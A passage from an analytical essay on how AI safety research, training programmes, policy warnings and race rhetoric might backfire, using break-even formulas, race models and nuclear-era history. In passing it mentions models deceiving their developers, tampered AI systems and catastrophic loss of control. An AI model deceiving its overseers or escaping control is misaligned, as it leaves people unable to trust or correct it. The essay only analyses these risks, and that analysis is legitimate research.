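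Even so, Mechanize shows how safety work can spill over into AI development without anyone abandoning their principles. Measuring what AI can't yet do takes similar skills to training AI to do it. Epoch gave its staff practice, contacts and a reputation, and some of them used these to start Mechanize, which many of Epoch's supporters consider dangerous. It is less clear whether Mechanize has sped up AI development, because other companies also sell training environments and AI developers build their own.

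### Where trainees go

Several programmes train people for careers in AI safety, and critics worry that some trainees end up making AI more powerful instead. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports on a survey of people who attended MATS's first four programmes. Fewer than half replied. Of the 72 who did, 78% said they worked on alignment or on keeping AI systems under control, and only one worked on capabilities.

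More recently, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* put the total number of fellows at 446 and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. This is a recruitment advertisement, so MATS had an incentive to choose a flattering figure. MATS also warns that its 2025 survey of 123 alumni over-represents successful alumni. Other programmes publish less information. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticises BlueDot for not defining such a role or giving the number of graduates behind the percentage.

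If the MATS figure is right, at least four alumni work on safety for every one who works on capabilities, even if all the others went into capabilities. One participant in a discussion of these programmes guessed that about a hundred new capabilities researchers would cancel out the benefit of one new safety researcher, and thought ten was also a reasonable guess. On either figure, MATS is clearly beneficial. But these surveys rely on job descriptions. They would have counted Christiano's RLHF work as safety, along with a job making a company's chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, which mainly helps the company sell it.

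### How much acceleration is too much?

A safety project lowers the total risk if

*c* > *r* × *d*,

where *c* is the amount by which it cuts the risk of catastrophe, *d* is the number of days by which it brings powerful AI closer, and *r* is the risk that each lost day adds. With invented figures, suppose a project cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million and each day of acceleration adds 1 in a million. It breaks even at a tenth of a day. If it speeds up AI by more than 2.4 hours, it does more harm than good.

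*r* could be even higher, which would make this standard stricter. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point, each extra day lowers it by about 27 in a million, and the project breaks even at just over five minutes of acceleration. The table applies both rates to the estimates of acceleration above, taking "a few days" to mean three.

| Source of the acceleration | Whose estimate | Time gained | Cut in risk needed, at 1 in a million per day | Cut in risk needed, at 1 percentage point per year |
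|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days | 0.0003 points | 0.008 points |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 0.0007–0.003 points | 0.02–0.08 points |
| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks | 0.006–0.011 points | 0.15–0.3 points |
| Longtermists and effective altruists at OpenAI | Forum commenter | 6 months–3 years | 0.02–0.1 points | 0.5–3 points |

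If RLHF helped alignment at all, that benefit easily outweighs a speedup of a few days. A three-year speedup might be harder to outweigh, because at the higher rate those employees would have had to cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points.

The value of *r* also depends on when the acceleration happens. Christiano argued that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because hardly anyone was doing much to reduce AI risk then. That holds if safety research grows as AI advances, so that speeding up AI makes researchers do much the same work a week earlier. But if safety research takes a fixed number of years however fast AI advances, the week is lost just before powerful AI arrives, when the most people will be working on the problem.

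Christiano also suggested that slowing down could backfire. If developers hold back useful methods, people will underestimate AI for longer and then catch up in a rush, with less time to react. He would prefer the first training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a developer already spending that much would have less room to scale up quickly. A reader replied that nobody has to rush once they discover what AI can do. In practice, companies have seldom chosen to wait when they could afford a larger model, so his concern is realistic. But the effect he describes only reduces the harm from acceleration and seems unlikely to make acceleration beneficial.

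### A small share of progress

Christiano's general defence is that safety researchers are a tiny fraction of the people advancing AI and a large fraction of the people making it safe. If 100,000 people work on advancing AI, and a safety researcher incidentally contributes a tenth as much as one of them, she speeds up progress by one part in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. If a thousand safety researchers together cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point each year, her share is 1 in 10 million. With the lower value of *r*, that would offset 2.4 hours of acceleration, about 270 times as much as she causes.

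This makes it hard to believe that the average safety researcher does net harm through spillover, unless the research achieves almost nothing. Christiano accepts that exception, but says the uselessness of the work would then be a better reason to stop.

However, the average obscures the people who matter most. One critic replied that if safety researchers are right about AI, they understand something that most of the field has missed, so they could speed it up out of proportion to their numbers. Christiano guessed that he had been among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI during his years at OpenAI. The 32-second calculation doesn't estimate the effect of individuals in the heavy tail, such as founders of leading companies and inventors of widely used training methods.

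### Should worried people work at AI companies?

Karnofsky argues for joining a leading AI company. Such a company can develop cheap safety measures that its competitors might copy, try out policies that governments could later require, and learn what advanced AI can do before anyone else. Some measures help even if only one company adopts them. For example, if attackers have secretly tampered with seven of the ten best AI systems, having three trustworthy ones is still much better than having none.

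Holden Karnofsky thinks many leaders of AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He rejects the idea that the companies all want to slow down and race only because the others do. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns left AI companies and capabilities research. He would like AI to move more slowly, but thinks slowing it this way would be bad overall, because the people left in charge would care less about safety. 80,000 Hours notes that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, its president.

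*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Habryka's unflattering summary of Anthropic's plan, which is to do a lot of capabilities research, gain influence, and then behave better than other AI companies. Critics say that such a company speeds up the race now in exchange for restraint it may never show. Its safety reputation also attracts talented people who would have refused to work for a less careful competitor.

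The forum commenter's estimate of six months to three years and Karnofsky's "slight slowing down" could both be right. OpenAI had few serious competitors in 2019, so a small group of talented people could make a large difference. By 2025, several companies had the money and staff to carry on without any one of them. An ordinary safety researcher therefore does less harm by joining a company today than in 2019. The lack of competitors in 2019 also weakens the defence that someone else would have done what the founders did just as soon.

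Anthropic's plan was easier to defend while it was following other companies, because they would have released similar models first. By mid-2026, according to Schmied, it had taken the lead. Other companies try to match the leader, so each improvement the leader makes has a larger effect on the race. The leader also has more power to slow the race, if it is willing to use it.

A researcher who looks for ways to catch a model deceiving its users does much less to speed up the AI race than one who trains the next model, even if both joined an AI company for the same reasons. Karnofsky's argument is strongest for the first job, and it supports the second only if the company would use its lead to make AI safer in ways that nobody else would.

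### What evidence would help

Several of these disagreements are factual and could be investigated. Historians could study whether others would have developed a technique anyway by looking for groups that reached it independently and measuring how far behind they were. RLHF is a poor test case because many of the people involved knew one another, but safety researchers have published dozens of other methods. Companies could train copies of one model with and without a safety technique and compare how useful customers find them, which would have settled much of the argument between Christiano and Habryka. They have probably already run many such comparisons without publishing them.

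The most useful evidence about people would come from programmes that track the applicants they narrowly rejected. If those applicants were as likely as accepted ones to end up in safety jobs and in capabilities jobs, the programme had little effect on either. When a group of safety-minded staff leaves a company, outsiders could check whether its models improve more slowly afterwards and whether its safety work gets worse. If Karnofsky is right, progress would barely slow but safety would suffer. To show that a careful company improves the others, observers would need to see competitors adopt its measures soon after it does, without governments or customers demanding them.

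We could not determine *r* from any of this, because there is no record of how the risk of an AI catastrophe changes when AI arrives a day sooner. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without decades more research will assume a high *r*, and will reject work that a more optimistic person would accept on the same evidence.

### Differential progress

The usual rule of thumb is differential progress, which means trying to speed up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. For a safety researcher, this means choosing work whose safety benefits outweigh the harm from any acceleration. The rule allows some acceleration. A researcher who refused to do anything that might make AI more useful would have to avoid most experiments on real systems, and would learn little about how they fail.

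The rule favors projects with a high *c*/*d* (the cut in risk per day of acceleration) in the break-even formula. But the project with the highest ratio doesn't always do the most good. Suppose project A cuts the risk by 0.1 in a million and speeds up AI by one hour, while project B cuts it by 5 in a million and speeds up AI by four days. If each day of acceleration adds 1 in a million to the risk, B is better, because it lowers the risk by a net 1 in a million, while A lowers it by about 0.06 in a million. If each day adds 2 in a million, A still helps slightly, but B raises the risk by 3 in a million. This gives researchers good reason to prefer A if they are unsure how dangerous acceleration is.

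Researchers can also lower *d* without giving up the project. They can test a method on models that companies have already released, publish their findings without the code that would make it easy to train a better system, or share them first with the people who need them for safety. These precautions are a small burden for a method that might become the next RLHF. For most other work, the likely spillover is so small that hiding the results would slow safety research more than it would slow AI development.

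## Can making a technology safer raise the total risk?

Safety research can raise the risk of a disaster without making any AI system more powerful, because people may use a safer system more often or more recklessly. Suppose each new version of an AI that a company deploys has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a safeguard cuts this to 6%. The safeguard lowers the total risk if the company deploys one version either way. But if the company deploys two because 6% seems low enough, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.94<sup>2</sup>, or 11.6%, which is higher than the 10% risk from deploying one version without the safeguard.

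This is an extreme case of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risky act less dangerous. If the safeguard lowers the risk per deployment from *p* to *p*′, and the number of deployments rises from *n* to *n*′, the total risk goes up when

(1 − *p*′)<sup>*n*′</sup> < (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For small risks, this roughly means that the number of deployments has to grow by a larger factor than the risk of each one shrinks. Cutting the risk per deployment from 10% to 6% raises the total risk only if the company deploys more than about 1.7 times as often, so ten planned deployments would have to become at least eighteen.

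A safeguard can backfire much more easily if it turns no deployments into one. Suppose the company refuses to release anything with more than a 5% chance of disaster, and researchers get the risk down from 10% to 4%. The risk the public faces goes from zero to 4%. (The public also gets whatever good the system does, but few benefits would justify a 4% chance of extinction.)

### Seat belts

The best-known dispute over risk compensation is about cars. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that the resulting deaths, including those of more pedestrians, had cancelled out the lives the equipment saved. Later researchers mostly found smaller effects. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples of the usual pattern,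 in which compensation reduces a safety technology's benefit but doesn't eliminate it.

Road safety is a poor guide to AI, though, because a speeding driver risks his own life to save a few minutes, while an AI company that cuts corners on safety imposes most of the danger on other people and might win an enormous market. *Notes on risk compensation*, which works through the economics using an AI lab as its example, leaves open how large the effect is for AI.

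### Racing to be first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

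A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

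*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *μ* = 2, they produce these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
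| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every column, the danger rises with the number of teams. A well-meaning researcher who founds another AI company could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if the new company is no more reckless than the others. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With *μ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

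Information also raises the risk in this table, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But this result assumes that the top score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states that allows for luck. A state that leads by *d* points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A one-point lead wins 73% of the time if *m* is 1, and 99% of the time if *m* is 5.

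They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Publishing everyone's capabilities makes close rivals compete harder but lets distant ones relax. Unless the race is highly decisive, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany wouldn't succeed in building one.

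Neither paper studies what happens when outside researchers make safety easier to achieve, but it is easy to work out for the 2013 model. If a team loses half as many points for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling *μ*. The risk always falls as *μ* rises, so competition alone doesn't make safety research raise the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, going from *μ* = 1 to *μ* = 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

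### When a safeguard backfires

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) gives the competitors another choice. Two states are gradually learning about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, if it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that fully masters the technology can use it safely, but its rival may do so first.

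In one example, enmity is fairly low, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. The states' behaviour depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- If the risk is above about 20%, neither state uses it before one of them has mastered the technology.
- If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, they use it only once the state that was behind has caught up.
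- If the risk is below about 17%, they both use it from the start.

Researchers who cut the risk from just above 20% to just below it therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because they make the most powerful version safe enough to be tempting. A much larger cut brings the total risk back down. These figures also depend on the states settling on the safest outcome when several are stable.

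Enmity between rivals makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals would use the riskiest version anyway. Trager and four colleagues reached a similar conclusion about companies in a separate model, which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. In that model, a safeguard helps when a company already pushes performance as far as it can, because the company has little room to respond by taking more risk. Extra risk-taking is most likely to cancel out small safety improvements at fairly careful companies, which have been holding back for the sake of safety and can use the improvements to catch up with their rivals.

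In this model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but the total risk rises only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

Two other results suggest that the mechanism isn't limited to these models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players took their opponent's last move into account and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. If only the leader adopts a safeguard, the players who are behind might be reassured if it slows the leader down, but might become more reckless if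 it speeds the leader up.

The answer also depends heavily on whether safety slows a system down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a "safety tax", in which keeping a system safe takes more computing power as its performance rises. Suppose doubling performance cuts safety by 29%, and doubling the computing power used for safety raises it by 41%. A company that doubles performance then has to double the computing power it uses for safety to keep the system as safe as before.

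But safety and performance don't always conflict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason in writing before they answer, which makes them more capable and easier to oversee. Companies adopt such methods readily, which helps safety but again raises the worry about capabilities spillover.

A reply to *Notes on risk compensation* accepts that compensation could exceed 100%, meaning that extra risk-taking more than cancels the safety gain, but argues that much technical safety work would still be valuable. When developers disagree about the danger, the one who most underestimates it is likely to go ahead. Research that gives them a shared picture of the risk makes such an outlier less likely. This is a good defence of research that measures danger, but a weaker defence of methods that only make a system slightly safer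 to sell.

Safety research could also raise the total risk if only careful companies use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that careful companies may turn down profitable contracts on safety grounds, while reckless ones ignore even convincing findings and gain ground. As Schmied noted, Anthropic's rise to the lead counts against this argument, at least for now.

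### Solving the problems that developers can see

In November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, published a more general argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI until the problem seems solved. An example is a chatbot that helps people build biological weapons. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy an AI without solving them. Dai lists several in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including the risk that advanced AI systems will be bad at philosophy and so make disastrous mistakes about what matters.

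If only legible problems hold up deployment, solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value. He thinks researchers can do the most good by making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies another drawback of haste. If AI advances twice as fast, developers replace each generation of systems in half the time, so each has half as long to help with safety research.

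The most important objection is that leaders don't wait for safety problems to be solved before deploying AI. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems do delay deployment. That reply keeps the argument logically valid, but if few problems delay deployment, the argument applies to very little safety research.

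Suppose, using invented numbers, that hidden problems carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research before deployment lowers this risk by two percentage points. Suppose also that the company faces one visible problem, which would take five years to solve without a particular research group and three years with it.

| | Without the group | With the group |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits for a solution | 10% (deploys in year 5) | 14% (deploys in year 3) |
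| The company deploys in year 3 regardless, and an unsolved visible problem adds its own 10% risk | 22.6% | 14% |

The group adds 4 percentage points of risk if the company waits, but removes 8.6 if it doesn't. It therefore does harm in expectation only if the company is more than about 68% likely to wait. Companies delay some releases, but I doubt they would hold one back for two years over most of the problems that safety researchers study.

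Several other replies to Wei Dai concern how to tell legible problems from illegible ones. Leaders may notice certain problems precisely because they are important, in which case his advice would send scarce researchers to study obscure questions that don't matter. Legibility also comes in degrees, and trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to clarify it. One commenter suggested leaving many of the philosophical problems until people have built an AI that lets them correct it. Others doubted that the argument was new, because some researchers already choose problems that AI companies haven't noticed but soon will.

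Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Wei Dai answered that the usual argument against making AI more powerful has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. He is right that the two arguments are similar, but a safety researcher at least removes one danger directly, which counts in her favour.

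His argument also implies that once people who follow his advice have made a problem legible, trying to solve it can start to do harm if other problems remain illegible. They would have to keep leaving subjects just as those subjects became respectable, which is when funders and employers would most want them to stay.

### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make the most sweeping argument of this kind. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be irresponsible to give it to her, because a fall from four feet might break a bone and a fall from much higher would kill her. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, on four premises:

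1. AI will eventually suffer a serious safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

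The argument doesn't apply to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later. The three philosophers also present the argument as a puzzle, since apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three strategies for resisting the argument. Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety system depends on fallible people, that near-perfect safety requires far more precision than destruction does, and that even if safety usually keeps pace, one period when it falls behind is enough for a catastrophe. Merely making disasters rarer doesn't help, because it postpones the next one until AI is more powerful.

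Those who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation is even harder than prevention, and that it could backfire by making the timing of failures more variable. For example, if the damage equals the square of the year in which AI fails, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 2 or year 8, the average damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 units. They concede that a measure that both prevents falls and softens them, such as handles fixed to the rock, could still be a great idea.

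The remaining strategy, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, looks beyond the first failure. People might learn from that failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. A catastrophe might also be coming whatever we do, in which case safety measures could at least prevent smaller disasters along the way. If a terrorist is going to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, it would be absurd to let him destroy it just to keep his first attack small. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming, and that a disaster in the village might lead the town to protect itself.

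That reply identifies what the argument really depends on. The climber stops climbing after she falls, but AI companies might repair the damage and carry on. Suppose an early disaster would do 10 units of damage and a later one 100. Without the safeguard, the early disaster happens, and there is a probability *z* that it frightens people into preventing the later one. With the safeguard, only the later disaster threatens, and there is a probability *q* that the safeguard prevents it too. The expected damage is 10 + 100(1 − *z*) without the safeguard and 100(1 − *q*) with it, so the safeguard is better whenever

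*q* > *z* − 0.1.

The safeguard has to be more than 90% reliable if an early disaster would certainly end the danger, but 20% is enough if there is only a 30% chance that it would. Italy closed its nuclear power stations within a few years of the Chernobyl disaster, whereas the chemical industry carried on after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people. AI is worth so much to the companies and governments building it that the chemical industry seems the closer parallel. That makes *z*, the chance that an early disaster would end the danger, fairly low and strengthens the case for safety measures.

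### False assurance

In all these arguments, the safeguard really works. If people only think it works, the result is worse. In the example at the start, suppose the company believes that a safeguard has cut the risk from 10% to 6%, when the risk is still 10%. If the company deploys twice, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%, instead of the 11.6% it expects.

A researcher acting in good faith can create false assurance by using a test that measures the wrong thing. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that a model may score better on a safety test because it is more capable overall. The paper recommended that researchers report changes in general ability alongside safety results, and try to improve safety more than it would have improved by default.

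In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. On many of the safety tests, the more capable models did better. Ren's team used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in general ability as progress in safety.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. If a more knowledgeable model tells users fewer falsehoods, those users are better off. But companies would have made the model more knowledgeable anyway, so a safety researcher who raises its truthfulness score by doing the same adds little and may speed up AI development. The score is also no evidence about whether the model would deceive its developers, which a more capable model could do more skilfully.

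Careless companies can also use good research as cover. Christiano worried about irresponsible projects being passed off as contributions to alignment. A company can publish safety papers, hire a few respected researchers and point to them whenever someone objects to its next model. OpenAI's short-lived promise of computing power for alignment may have been sincere, but the people it reassured had less reason to press for anything binding.

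It is hard to show that false assurance has changed a decision, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find some reason to, and would often have released it without the misleading test. The danger is greatest when a regulator or a company has agreed in advance to base the decision on a particular test, because a flawed test can then lead to the release of a model that people would otherwise have stopped. Researchers who design these tests can reduce the danger by hiding a known flaw in a model and checking whether the test detects it.

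## How can policy advice, warnings and bids for influence backfire?

A researcher who warns a government about a dangerous technology usually hopes that officials will prepare defences or make rules. They might instead decide to build it before anyone else does. They might also replace one danger with another, or dismiss the warning and treat the researcher as an opponent from then on. (Warnings can give attackers ideas too, but these harms come from the people whom the researcher meant to persuade.)

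### The letter to Roosevelt

In December 1938, scientists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of the atom that makes nuclear weapons possible. The US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* notes that many of the scientists who alerted the American government had recently left Europe and felt the threat from Nazi Germany especially keenly. One of them, the physicist Leo Szilard, worked with Einstein on a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that a uranium bomb was conceivable but far from certain, and that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He also pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

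Germany had started first. In April 1939, the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German War Office about an explosive many times more powerful than any existing one, and the War Office began to support uranium research. German reactor experiments were still comparable to American ones in October 1940, but the Americans pulled far ahead from about 1941. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its scientists were still trying to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

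Scholars still disagree about whether Germany really tried to build an atomic bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. It spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if a determined effort had begun by about mid-1940, and even then success was unlikely. The historian Mark Walker, whom they criticise, thinks German scientists did as much as they could with the resources they had. Both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the enormous industrial effort that a bomb required.

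### How much did the letter cause?

According to *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, Einstein's letter to Roosevelt began a slow series of events that led to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and then to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This account is more careful than the popular story, in which Einstein wrote to Roosevelt and Roosevelt started the project.

In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt changed much. Roosevelt responded by setting up an advisory committee on uranium, which initially approved $6,000 for materials. The committee paid for experiments to test whether reactors or bombs were feasible. By early 1941, it had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon.

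The decisive push came from Britain, where a similar committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. The chairman of the American committee didn't pass on the British report. The physicist Mark Oliphant then crossed the Atlantic and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research, to take control of the work and speed it up. The work became a real bomb-making programme in late 1942.

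Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that another part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee anyway, since the navy's research laboratory was already looking into uranium. He accepted that the committee might have helped by involving scientists who would otherwise have been doing other war work. He described his interpretation as stronger than most, but didn't expect serious historians of physics to find it very controversial.

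If Wellerstein is right, the letter is a poor example of a warning that started a race. But another warning did lead to the British committee. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham who also feared a German bomb, wrote it in the spring of 1940. Einstein had told Roosevelt that a bomb was conceivable, whereas Frisch and Peierls explained how one could work and how little uranium it might need. A warning is more likely to start a race if officials also learn from it that they could win.

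### Races against nobody

American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked around mid-1942, as their own programme was moving from research to production. That June, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, became convinced that trying to build a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 instead.

Nobody in America knew this, so hurrying may still have been the right decision given the evidence they had. Suppose an adviser in 1942 thought Germany had a 20% chance of getting the bomb first unless the Allies hurried. Hurrying was worthwhile if a German monopoly would have been more than four times as bad as introducing nuclear weapons early for no reason. Most people would have chosen to hurry at those odds, and many still would.

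A researcher who helps to start a project by warning of a rival can't count on stopping it when the rival drops out. By late November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found strong evidence that German work on the bomb hadn't gone beyond research and development. If that cut the adviser's estimate from 20% to 1%, a German monopoly would have had to be 99 times as bad to justify carrying on for the same reason. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on learning that the Germans had given up, but few of his colleagues did, because by then they had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan.

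In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, and many of his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) uses this case to argue that experts should resist alarmist voices and learn as much as possible about a rival's abilities and intentions before they urge their own side to speed up.

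The article also concedes that not every sprint is a mistake. Governments have sometimes underestimated their rivals. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. We therefore can't infer from the two famous false alarms how often warnings of a race are wrong, but they do show that talented, well-informed people can share such a mistake for years.

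### Talk of an AI race

Formal models of races usually assume that the competitors already want to win, but whether they do may depend on how people talk about the technology. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore treated both the race and the story of a race as dangers. They feared that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. They suggested that researchers describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

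A warning can help create the danger it describes. For example, an American researcher might tell officials that China is racing, leading them to spend more to stay ahead. If Chinese officials respond in kind, the original claim becomes true. Both governments might have preferred a slower pace, but each can now cite the other's behaviour as a reason not to slow down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for America to race ahead on AI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027, and that it would then improve itself so quickly that the first country to control it would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought AI companies' security was so poor that China could easily steal their work. He expected the US government to take charge, and wanted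 America and its allies to keep a big enough lead to slow down for safety at the critical moment.

Critics replied that this plan would help create the race it was meant to win, and that a government determined to stay ahead would be unlikely to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. They also noted that Aschenbrenner had started an investment firm that would profit from rapid progress. His defenders said he was describing a competition that already existed, and that officials who didn't understand the stakes would make worse decisions. His advice on security is the easiest to defend, because a developer can't enforce safety rules on whoever steals its models.

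In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar, but that isn't evidence that he caused the recommendation. Commercial competition and existing tension with China would have given the commission plenty of reasons to make it without him.

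Karnofsky suggested a less provocative goal in the 80,000 Hours interview, just after Wiblin raised the danger that a country expecting total defeat might start a pre-emptive war. He said he personally wouldn't be excited about gaining a lead in order to crush everyone else and impose American values. Governments could instead aim to get through the arrival of advanced AI without big changes in the balance of power. He thought this might be easier to agree on, and as good an outcome as anyone can get. But such reassurance requires each side to believe the other, and a state about to gain an overwhelming advantage will find it hard to convince its rivals.

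### A few hands or many?

Even when officials follow it exactly, a researcher's advice can reduce the risk of one kind of catastrophe while increasing the risk of another. The clearest example is advice on how many groups should control powerful AI.

If only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, it is easier for governments to inspect them and for the companies to agree to slow down. Fewer groups can make a fatal mistake, and terrorists have fewer places to look for help. But whoever controls those companies might be able to seize power, and nobody else would have AI strong enough to resist. Spreading the technology widely reduces that risk but makes accidents and misuse more likely.

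Anthony DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, a collection of remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, includes a November 2025 conversation between Wiblin and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Toner said that people who worry about extinction often like the idea of having only a few players, but have to face the question of what happens next. She said that when small groups have held great power in the past, it has usually gone badly for everyone else. Wiblin observed that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

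That range is wide enough to reverse the advice. Suppose a policy of central control would halve the risk of losing control but add five percentage points to the risk that somebody seizes power permanently, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad.

| Risk of losing control without the policy | Reduction from central control | Added risk of a seizure of power | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
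| 50% | 25 points | 5 points | 20 points lower |
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points | none |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 5 points | 4.95 points higher |

If an adviser believes the first row and persuades a government to adopt the policy, but the third row is correct, the adviser does great harm. The added five points are just as uncertain, and the answer also depends on how bad a dictatorship would be compared with extinction.

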